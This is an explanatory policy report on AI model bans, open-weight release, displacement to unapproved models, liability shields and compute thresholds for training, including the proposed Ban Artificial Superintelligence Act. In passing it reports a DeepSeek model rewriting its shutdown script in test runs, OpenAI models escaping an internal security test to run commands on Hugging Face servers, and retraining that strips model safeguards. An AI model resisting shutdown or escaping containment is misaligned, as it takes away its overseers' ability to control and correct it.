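# AI model bans, the shift to unapproved models, and legal protection for compliant developers

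## What is an AI ban, and what is an unapproved model?

An AI ban is a legal rule that forbids people or organisations to make, publish, share or use certain artificial intelligence models. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. During training, a computer processes a very large amount of data and adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to improve the program's outputs. A ban may apply to developers, which are the organisations that train models, or to deployers, which are organisations that use models in their work or build them into products.

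Supporters of such rules fear that models will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or that future systems will escape human control. Some governments also distrust foreign suppliers. Critics reply that a ban binds only organisations that a court or regulator can reach, while everyone else keeps using models no authority has approved. Supporters answer that binding the reachable organisations is enough, because they own the data centres and hosting services and account for most of the demand. The main alternative would keep models legal and reward developers who meet safety rules by shielding them from lawsuits or covering their losses with public money.

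In this debate, an unapproved model is one that a rule forbids or that has not passed a check the rule requires. The term describes only the model's status under that rule, so an unapproved model may be harmless, and people may still be able to download it for free. The same model can be forbidden in a defence ministry but legal in a nearby office.

### Four kinds of ban

Bans differ first in what they forbid.

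- **Training.** A training ban forbids anyone to create a certain kind of model, as the proposal that the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders summarises in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would do for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks.
- **Release.** A release ban lets a developer train a model but stops it from publishing the weights, or sets a condition on publishing them: under a Senate bill of September 2025, the US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without joining a federal testing programme.
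- **Access.** An access ban closes a model to certain people, as the US government did on June 12, 2026, when, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it ordered that company to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models.
- **Use.** A use ban keeps a model out of certain organisations: AGORA's copy of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems, and forbids contractors to use it on Pentagon contracts.

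The details of a ban often make it narrower or wider than its name suggests. The Senate bill would require a developer to take part in the testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request, but the developer could then release the model whatever the tests found. The bill's definition of release includes selling access to a model that stays on the developer's own computers. The penalty for violating the bill would be at least $1 million a day.

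The Pentagon ban requires the removal of AI from DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The enacted text requires the Secretary of Defense only to "consider" guidance excluding other companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary can also waive the ban case by case, for purposes including research and critical missions. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the ban more broadly, as a prohibition on AI from those four countries as well as on DeepSeek's.

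Some laws combine several prohibitions. Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program designed to generate child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The section was not in force when the Act became law. Unlike the four examples above, it applies to a private person who only keeps a forbidden model on a laptop. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the offence targets offenders who adapt ordinary models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers.

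### Closed and open-weight models

Whether a ban can still work after a model has come out depends largely on where the weights are.

With a closed model, the weights stay on computers that the developer owns or rents. A user sends a request through a web page, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The request travels to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Every use therefore needs the developer's cooperation. The developer can check who is asking, block some requests, keep records, suspend an account or switch the whole model off, as Anthropic did for all its customers on the day of the June order.

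An open-weight model is one that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure" (industry letter published by Microsoft, 2026). The term overlaps with "open source" but does not mean the same thing. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights*, open-source software usually comes under standard licences that grant broad rights, whereas open-weight models often carry custom terms that may limit commercial use or forbid training a competitor. The file still works for someone who breaks those terms. After downloading it, a user can disconnect from the internet, share the weights with a friend and retrain the model to drop its refusals. The developer is not involved and may never find out. It can delete the file from its own website, but not the copies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said open weights may carry more risk than closed ones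 partly because "they cannot be withdrawn" after release.

DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as open weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company announced in December 2026 that it would approve the two kinds of release separately, so approval of a hosted service no longer covers open-weight release. About a week earlier, the research organisation Concordia AI had reported a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so in 40% of runs without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. The exact figures should not be given much weight, because they cover one behaviour in one evaluation. But such filters run on the provider's servers, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

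Draft Chinese export rules treat the two kinds of distribution differently for a similar reason. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) answered reporters' questions on its export-control catalogue and said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. Letting foreigners use the same model through an API or a website would not, because the model stays in China. The draft would allow open release under automatically granted licences, and it does not cover technology that is already public.

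A closed model also becomes as hard to recall as an open-weight one if a thief or a careless employee leaks its weights. And many people who use open-weight models never download them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.8 terabytes, far more than the working memory of a personal computer. Most users of such a model will rent access from a hosting company. A government can order that company to stop offering the model, but the file will remain in circulation.

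The kinds of ban therefore differ in when they can work. A release ban has to take effect before the model is published. An access ban needs someone who controls access to the model, and nobody controls access to weights that have already been downloaded. A use ban can work at any time, whether or not the model's weights have been downloaded, because it restricts the user. For example, the Pentagon can keep DeepSeek off its own machines however many copies exist elsewhere.

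### Who pays when a model causes harm

The alternative to banning models relies on tort liability, the duty to pay for harm done to others, which the injured party enforces by suing. In negligence, the most common kind of claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that there was a loss to compensate. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Liability is meant to make companies careful in advance, as well as to compensate the people they hurt.

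How these rules apply to AI developers is partly unsettled. The American magazine Reason (2025) wrote that two lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers who had formed attachments to chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, might clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (2026), China's highest court has chosen a fault-based rule for generative AI that exists only as software, so a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault.

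People who want to protect developers from such claims propose several different things, and often call all of them a liability shield. A hypothetical accident shows how they differ. A cold-storage company runs its refrigerators with software built on a developer's model. One night the model misreads a sensor and turns off the cooling, spoiling $10 million of a hospital's vaccines. The developer had met every official safety rule, but it had warned nobody that its own tests showed the model misreading such sensors. In this example, the storage company did nothing wrong, the hospital has no insurance, and a court with all the facts would find the developer careless. Leaving legal fees aside, the loss falls as follows.

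| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital is left with | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $10 million | nothing to bear | nothing |
| Immunity from suit | nothing | $10 million loss | nothing |
| Presumption of due care, and the hospital obtains the test results | $10 million | nothing to bear | nothing |
| Presumption of due care, and the hospital cannot obtain them | nothing | $10 million loss | nothing |
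| Damages cap of $2 million | $2 million | $8 million loss | nothing |
| Government indemnity | nothing | nothing to bear | $10 million |

When a developer has immunity, the judge dismisses the claim without considering whether the developer was careless, so the test results may never become public.

A rebuttable presumption of due care lets the case go ahead, but the court presumes that a developer who followed the rules acted carefully unless the hospital shows otherwise. A claimant in a negligence case must prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption changes less than it may seem to. Ordinarily, though, obeying a safety rule is only one piece of evidence that a company took care. Under the presumption, it is enough to win unless the claimant rebuts it, and a statute can require especially strong evidence to do so. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the hospital can get the developer's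 records. The presumption doesn't help a developer under strict liability, because liability there doesn't depend on whether the developer took care.

A liability cap limits the damages a developer can owe, but the two sides can still dispute who was at fault. The cap makes no difference when an accident costs less than the capped amount, but it makes a very large difference in a catastrophe.

Indemnity is a promise by someone else to pay the developer's legal losses. It is the only one of the four that protects the developer without taking anything from the hospital, because whoever made the promise pays. Governments make such promises, and so do some suppliers of hosted AI services, which indemnify their customers against certain claims. Cooley warns that a business running an open-weight model on its own machines may have no such promise.

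A safe harbour is a rule that protects people or organisations from some legal claims if they meet stated conditions. The protection may be immunity, a presumption or a cap, so a developer or hospital can learn very little about it from the name alone.

### The two claims in dispute

The argument over bans intensified in July 2026, after Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter asking the US government to leave open-weight models unrestricted. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that it had never sought a ban on these models and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. By mid-October, the United States had procurement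 bans on Chinese models but no general ban, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

The first claim is that bans move activity to unapproved models, which is usually called displacement. This can happen in two ways. Developers may move. In 2024 NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, warned in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that limits on publishing weights could push investment and talent into more permissive countries. Users may also switch models. Gordon expected this after the June order, which he thought might give a large boost to open models, including Chinese ones (*Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, 2026). Both were predictions. NTIA was listing possible drawbacks of a policy, and Gordon was writing four days after the order.

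Amodei argued that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would do nothing about bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That may well be right, but it concerns how much good a ban does. Displacement is a separate concern, that a ban may also make things worse by sending law-abiding people to models that nobody has checked. A criminal who would have used a forbidden model anyway has not been displaced by the ban. An essay in Tech Policy Press took the other side from Amodei in August 2026, arguing that compulsory safety reviews have no force unless models that fail them are banned, and so some way of restricting dangerous open-weight models has to be found.

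The second claim is that legal protection would keep more developers within the rules. Testing costs developers money and delays them. If passing also made them harder to sue, some that would otherwise move abroad or skip a voluntary check might agree to be tested. This assumes that developers fear lawsuits enough to accept the expense and delay in return for protection.

Either claim could be true without the other. A ban could send thousands of businesses to downloaded models whose makers have no assets in the country and never expect to appear in its courts. The first claim would then be right, but legal protection would offer those makers nothing they wanted. Alternatively, a ban could cause little displacement because hosting companies obey it and few people can run a large model on their own. Legal protection might still persuade domestic developers to accept tests that no law requires.

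## Whom does a ban bind?

A ban falls on liable organisations, meaning those with assets, a legal address and business to lose. A regulator can fine a cloud company, but it can do little to someone who publishes a model under a false name and owns nothing. Both sides of the dispute accept this but disagree about what follows from it.

### The argument that binding companies is enough

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, and the pseudonymous commentator "prinz" argued that a government could make a ban effective even though individuals could still download weights. They said it could forbid companies to use, host or provide unapproved models, and add criminal penalties for using them to cause harm.

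Such a ban does not depend on controlling the files. A bank that could cut its software costs by running a forbidden model would have to weigh the saving against a fine and the loss of public contracts, and most banks would probably buy an approved model instead. Cloud companies face a similar choice. If they drop the model, anyone without the hardware to run it loses access too, including people the government doesn't know about. The Tech Policy Press essay that called for compulsory safety reviews relied on this point. It compared such a ban with gun laws and argued that bad actors would need a platform such as Hugging Face, which distributes model files, or servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A US ban can reach all of these companies.

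A government might get much of this effect without a formal ban. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) quotes an anonymous source who called what was happening "slower and more durable" and pointed to procurement rules, threats of trade restrictions and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Axios also reported that officials had killed several plans of this kind the year before. Even so, a company's lawyers may well advise against using a model long before any ban.

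A government can probably shrink the commercial use of a model, but how much harm that prevents depends on which harm the government fears. A hidden flaw in a Chinese model would do the most damage inside a bank or a power company, and a ban reaches those organisations directly. Criminal hackers are harder to reach. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi relayed AI policy researcher Yo Shavit's point that a US-only ban would interfere with Americans' use of open models, but stopping the threats behind the ban would take cooperation from China and other countries. The criminal penalties Mollick and prinz proposed target people who do harm, but breaking into computers is already a crime, and a further penalty deters only those who expect to get caught.

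### Gomes's displacement argument

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the fullest version of the opposing case. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative moves the danger somewhere harder to see. Some people would use AI informally, without their employers' knowledge. Others would depend more on foreign cloud companies or move to providers outside Western regulation. In each case, AI use would move away from places that outsiders can at least partly audit.

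The paper compares three regimes. In one, the government restricts models without offering a supervised alternative, and demand moves to hidden systems, offshore providers and illegal supply chains. In another, it restricts models but also offers an alternative, such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised access. More users then stay where auditors can see them, although people determined to avoid oversight still leave.

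Gomes prefers the third regime, in which weights circulate freely and the controls are built into the chips. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on registered installations, so that nobody could secretly copy them. Each chip would also have to report regularly to an oversight authority or lose some of its functions.

The best-supported claim is that people evade restrictions. Gomes cites a network that the US Department of Justice broke up, which had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. But this case concerns physical goods, and it does not show how many buyers the export controls stopped.

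The paper's evidence about models is weaker. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. Users therefore have alternatives, but the growth took place while open-weight models were legal almost everywhere, so it does not show that a restriction drove anyone to them. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey about employees who use forbidden AI tools, but it deals with company rules rather than laws. Restrictions plausibly push users toward unapproved models, but the size of the effect is conjecture because none of this evidence compares the use of models before and after a government restricted them.

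The predictions about the other two regimes have even less support. Gomes gives no example of a government that offered monitored, subsidised access and then counted how many users stayed. The third regime depends on chips that mostly do not exist yet, and older chips without the controls would keep running for years. Some protected computing is available today, but mainly on general-purpose processors. In a study that Gomes cites, graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, were on average about 12 times as fast as those processors. Gomes also accepts that overly demanding rules would push users towards uncontrolled hardware, so the third regime could also cause displacement.

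The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title suggests. Gomes grants that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel the gain where no supervised alternative exists. This is compatible with much of what Mollick and prinz proposed. An American company that had to give up Kimi K3 could pay more for a model from OpenAI or Google. A ministry in a poorer country might not have that option. According to research Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. If Gomes is right, displacement should be strongest where banned models are hard to replace.

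### What each actor can lose, and what it can do instead

**Large developers** have the most to lose. A regulator can fine them, cancel their government contracts or stop them from selling a model. The Commerce Department sent its June order to Anthropic as a letter. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the order's licence requirement covered even the company's foreign employees in the United States. By July, thezvi wrote, no American company could release a truly frontier model, open or closed, without White House permission.

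A large developer can comply, negotiate, keep a model for internal use or go to court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the US Constitution's protection of speech probably does not cover model weights. They nevertheless classify limits on open release or API access as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before publication, and American courts are generally suspicious of such rules. A developer could in principle move abroad, but it would have to leave its data centres, staff and customers behind or keep them within the regulator's reach.

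**Start-ups** face the same laws with fewer lawyers. Many don't train models, but adapt open-weight ones or sell access to them. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, argued that shutting Chinese models out of the United States would demolish this part of the economy, because products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve. Lambert writes in support of open models, and "demolish" may be too strong if American open-weight models catch up, but losing the Chinese models would still hurt these companies. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

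After a ban, a start-up could pay for a closed model, stay with an older approved one or move abroad. It might also keep using the banned model and hope nobody checks, since a company with few assets has less to fear from a large fine.

**Cloud hosts** are the most useful target, because one order to a host affects all its customers. According to Axios, the White House considered an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Hosting would remain legal under such a rule, but a cautious host would stop offering the models because it cannot inspect billions of parameters and rule out every hidden flaw.

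Hosts are a chokepoint because hardware is concentrated in so few firms that regulating them affects everyone who depends on them. Gomes cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group, that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. These figures support Mollick and prinz more than they support Gomes. If American hosts turn a customer away, the customer can still look for a Chinese host or a small one in a third country, but most of the world's capacity is in the United States.

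Corporate deployers are easy to punish but hard to monitor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A company can run such a model on its own servers without telling anyone, or buy software from a supplier that does so.

In November 2026 the US government was considering a rule that would deal with part of this problem by requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The rule would cover Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* also mentions the delivery company DoorDash. A well-known company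 would probably disclose its use or switch models, because an employee could expose a false statement. But the company can disclose only what it knows about its suppliers.

**Foreign laboratories** can lose their customers in the country that imposes the ban. American officials have considered adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations under trade restrictions. Axios said a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. In July, Uren thought some listings seemed certain (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). According to Zhou, the government had listed none of the open-weight laboratories by mid-October.

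The European Union requires foreign developers to appoint a representative inside the bloc so that it can enforce its rules against them. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued that enforcement against DeepSeek showed that this requirement achieves little when the weights spread as copied files. A developer banned in one market can also sell in others. Brookings compares this to electric cars, where steep American tariffs have kept Chinese cars out of the United States while Chinese makers have rapidly come to dominate other markets.

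A foreign laboratory can still be held liable in its own country. Lambert notes that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, is publicly traded and has a share price to protect. The Chinese government could stop it from publishing weights far more easily than the US government could.

**Anonymous releasers** have almost nothing a regulator can take. They may have no known name and no business, and some only modify models that other people trained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A model may also be modified several times in different countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a harm. A regulator can order a platform to remove the file, but the releaser can upload it again under another name. Even the industry letter that Microsoft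 published in defence of open weights concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace.

**Individual users** can go to prison if the law makes possession or harmful use a crime, but only if the police find them. Someone with a modern laptop can run a small model offline, while a very large one usually requires a host, which may obey the ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that people can use a model they have downloaded but cannot turn it into a frontier model of their own, because that takes far too much compute. Early critics of open AI did not expect this limit. If every liable developer stopped publishing, individuals would keep the models they had and would get few better ones.

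### When a leaky ban still reduces risk

A ban can reduce total harm even if it doesn't reach everyone. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model that causes an average of $1,000 of harm a year at each, or $1 million in total. The government bans it. Some companies stop using AI for that work, and the rest move to an unapproved model that causes an average of $2,000 of harm a year at each. Total harm falls to $600,000 if 300 companies move, but rises to $1.2 million if 600 do. Because the new model is twice as harmful, the ban reduces harm only if fewer than half of the companies move. If the new model were five times as harmful, the limit would be a fifth. This invented example leaves out the benefits that companies lose when they give up a useful tool.

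In this example the government bans the safer of the two models. If it banned the riskier one instead, companies could easily comply by switching to the safer model, and each switch would reduce the total risk. To achieve this, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes opening the market to any model, Chinese or American, that passes safety tests. Displacement is a much greater danger when a ban removes a well-supervised model and leaves users with unsupervised ones.

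The number of users drawn to models beyond a ban's reach therefore matters a great deal. The investment firm a16z wrote that 80% of developers building with open-source tools used Chinese ones. The firm had a reason to stress this figure, since it invests in AI start-ups and was arguing for more American open models. The figure also leaves out everyone who builds on closed models. Even so, it suggests that a sudden ban on Chinese models would affect many ordinary businesses. Most of these businesses can be held liable, though, and would probably obey.

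Counting the users a ban reaches is a poor way to judge its effect on catastrophic risk. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years to organise. One person who escaped the ban could then do more harm than all the complying companies had prevented. This kind of risk depends mainly on how capable the best model outside the ban's reach is.

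That model has usually been some months behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and Astral Codex Ten at about six months. The gap may be wider for some dangerous skills. British and American government testers found Kimi K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

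With a six-month gap between closed and open-weight models, a ban on the leading models mostly delays the spread of their capabilities. If a closed model becomes able to find serious software flaws in January, an open-weight model may do the same by July. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems. But if the ban also stops liable developers from improving their models while foreign laboratories continue, the gap will shrink.

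A ban may also remove the most careful suppliers first, because companies with the most to lose are the quickest to withdraw. For example, if a ban closed DeepSeek's hosted service but left the weights in circulation, people could still run the model, but without the provider's filters.

Two formal models show that badly aimed rules can backfire, though neither estimates how often this happens. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) considers a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. It proves that, under certain assumptions about costs, a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, because the developer can respond by leaving more of the safety work to the specialist. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines rules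 that penalise developers for not being open enough, and finds that a developer releases nothing when both the required openness and the penalty are too high.

Liable companies are also not always careful. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test in July 2026 and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Regulators can reach OpenAI about as easily as any developer in the world, and it builds some of the most capable models. A ban that bound only companies like OpenAI would miss many people, but it would cover the systems most able to do damage.

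The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which is critical of restrictions, asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. Restrictions do control a capability while only a few liable companies have it. Once someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same thing, they mainly affect people who obey the law or cannot run the model themselves.

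## Can governments stop the training of advanced models?

A model gets most of its capabilities in training, so a government that stops a training run in time does not have to track down copies of the weights. It also has fewer organisations to watch, because a large run needs expensive equipment that is hard to hide.

### Why training is the easiest stage to police

Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The chips mostly go into data centres owned by large technology and cloud companies. A government can therefore restrict who buys or rents the chips, or where data centres are built.

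Developers rarely publish what a leading run costs, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, rents for $2 an hour and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Those are plausible figures for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Newer chips do more for each dollar and each watt. To finish a run in 100 days, a developer would need roughly this much:

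| Size of run (operations) | Chips | Power | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | $1.4 billion |

The rental figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments. The largest run would draw as much power as about 300,000 American homes, and the local power company would know about the site long before it opened. The smallest would fit in part of an ordinary data centre and cost about as much as a mid-budget film. A government can therefore police the largest runs easily, but enforcement gets harder as it extends the limits to smaller ones.

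The Senate bill of September 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that was high enough to capture only frontier models. Developers have since had more than a year to build larger data centres, so the biggest training runs are probably well above the threshold.

The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites 2025 figures in which the United States and China have about nine-tenths of GPU cluster performance, most of it in the United States. A limit that both governments enforced would therefore cover nearly all known capacity. An American developer that moved abroad to escape a training ban would also have trouble finding enough chips, whereas a user who wants a banned open-weight model needs only a copy of the file.

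Cloud companies could do much of the monitoring. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make them check customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and keep records of large jobs. This monitoring suits training better than everyday use because a customer training a large model rents thousands of chips for months, while ordinary users send vast numbers of small requests, often through automated programs. If a developer owns its data centres, a regulator would have to inspect them directly because no cloud company is involved.

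A cruder approach is to halt the construction of new data centres. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would do this until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. Nobody can secretly build a site of several hundred megawatts, so the rule would be simple to enforce. But companies could go on training in the data centres they already have, and the halt would also block sites meant only to run existing models.

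### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced a more direct ban on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23. Its full text is now public. The bill, as described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

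The first definition seems to have narrowed during September. The earlier summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A model that equals people at many tasks but surpasses them at few might fall under that wording but not the later one.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that firms would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. According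 to the September 3 summary, the department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend partly on how quickly Congress funded the department and the Senate confirmed its head. A hostile administration could prolong the pause by not hiring anyone, or end it quickly by issuing weak rules.

The penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and, according to the September 3 summary, "the corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Prison would matter even to the founders of a start-up with few assets, who may not care much if a fine bankrupts the company.

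*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises. It quotes statements by Meta and OpenAI that they would stop development if a technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and a similar commitment that Anthropic made in 2023. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who are quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

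The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. No hearing or vote appears to have been reported by early December. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

### Defining the forbidden model

Developers need to know whether a training run is legal before they start it. The word "superintelligence" doesn't help much, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. *The problem with defining an AGI*, an essay by a lawyer, criticises proposals that define the forbidden system as whatever could lead to human extinction. A rule based only on that outcome cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The essay recommends that lawmakers instead define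 the features that could lead to the disaster.

The Sanders and Casar bill partly avoids this problem, because its second definition covers what a system can do rather than what it has done. But it is hard to see how anyone would safely test whether a model can disempower humanity. Under the first definition, a prosecutor could list hundreds of tasks at which a model beats people, and the developer could list hundreds at which it fails. Neither list would settle whether the model beats people at "most" tasks, because there is no agreed list of all tasks. This vagueness is more serious because the bill carries a 20-year sentence, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to follow.

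The bill also names "precursor" traits, which are meant to catch dangerous systems earlier. Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Casar described a ban on systems with these traits, but Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch for. A strict reading could forbid models already in use, since some may have these traits. The sponsors' September 3 announcement listed systems that subvert shutdown commands among those to be banned, and the DeepSeek model that Concordia AI tested sometimes tried to do that.

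A compute threshold is much clearer. A developer can calculate in advance how many operations a run will take, and a regulator can check that number against the size of the data centre and the length of the run. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure as the Sanders and Casar bill, 10²⁵ operations, but with milder consequences. The bill would make the developer of a model above the line stop, while the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. That presumption brings extra duties, and the developer can try to rebut it.

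A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ to train today. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for that capability by two-thirds every year, the run would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. About five weeks later, it would fall below the threshold, and developers could legally train the model that the law was meant to prevent.

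More generally, the number of years is log(*F*/*L*) ÷ log(*r*), where *F* is the compute the forbidden model takes today, *L* is the legal limit and *r* is the factor by which the requirement shrinks each year. With a limit of 10²⁵, the delay would be:

| Compute needed each year | Model that takes 10²⁶ today | Model that takes 10²⁷ today |
|---|---|---|
| falls to a half | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
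| falls to a third | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| falls to a tenth | 1 year | 2 years |

These rates are assumptions, and a ban might change them. Developers discover many improvements while working on large models, so a law that stopped large runs could also slow those discoveries. However, *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) says progress is already fast enough that a new model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations can probably beat larger models that are several months old. If those older models used ten times as much compute, the requirement is shrinking even faster than the bottom row assumes. Lifland and colleagues point out this weakness even though they support the bill and want AI development to slow down.

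Lawmakers could lower the limit every year to keep pace. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year, it would be about 4 × 10²² operations after five years. At the chip speed assumed above, a dozen chips could complete a run of that size in 100 days for less than $60,000. The law would then cover university departments and small companies, and inspectors would have little chance of finding every violator. A training ban can therefore delay advanced models by several years, but it becomes steadily harder to enforce if the same capability keeps getting cheaper.

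LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute thresholds an excellent first filter and recommends pairing them with tests of what models can do. It also advises lawmakers to schedule regular reviews and to name a body with the expertise to update the definition. The Senate bill of September 2025 would make updates slower, because a new definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, so it would drop by about half during an eight-month delay.

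California's SB 27, which a state senator introduced in December 2026, is meant to slow training without forbidding it. The bill would apply mainly to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. It would cap the percentage of compute they could use for that research and make them wait before using a new model to speed up their own AI research. The bill leaves the cap and the length of the wait blank.

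Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, describe several gaps in it. The limits would begin in April 2027, but independent checks of the companies' compute reports would not start until October 2028. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and so could report a favourable figure. Companies could also do their research with models just under 10²⁵ operations or leave some of it to start-ups that the limits do not cover. All of these organisations can be sued or fined, so the main problem is that the law leaves them legal ways to carry on.

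### Ways around a limit on training

Smuggling is the best-documented way around the controls. If the chips in the $160 million case that Gomes cites cost $30,000 each, roughly the price of the H100 generation, the network smuggled about 5,300. Running together at the speed assumed earlier, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about eight weeks, or one of 10²⁶ in about 18 months.

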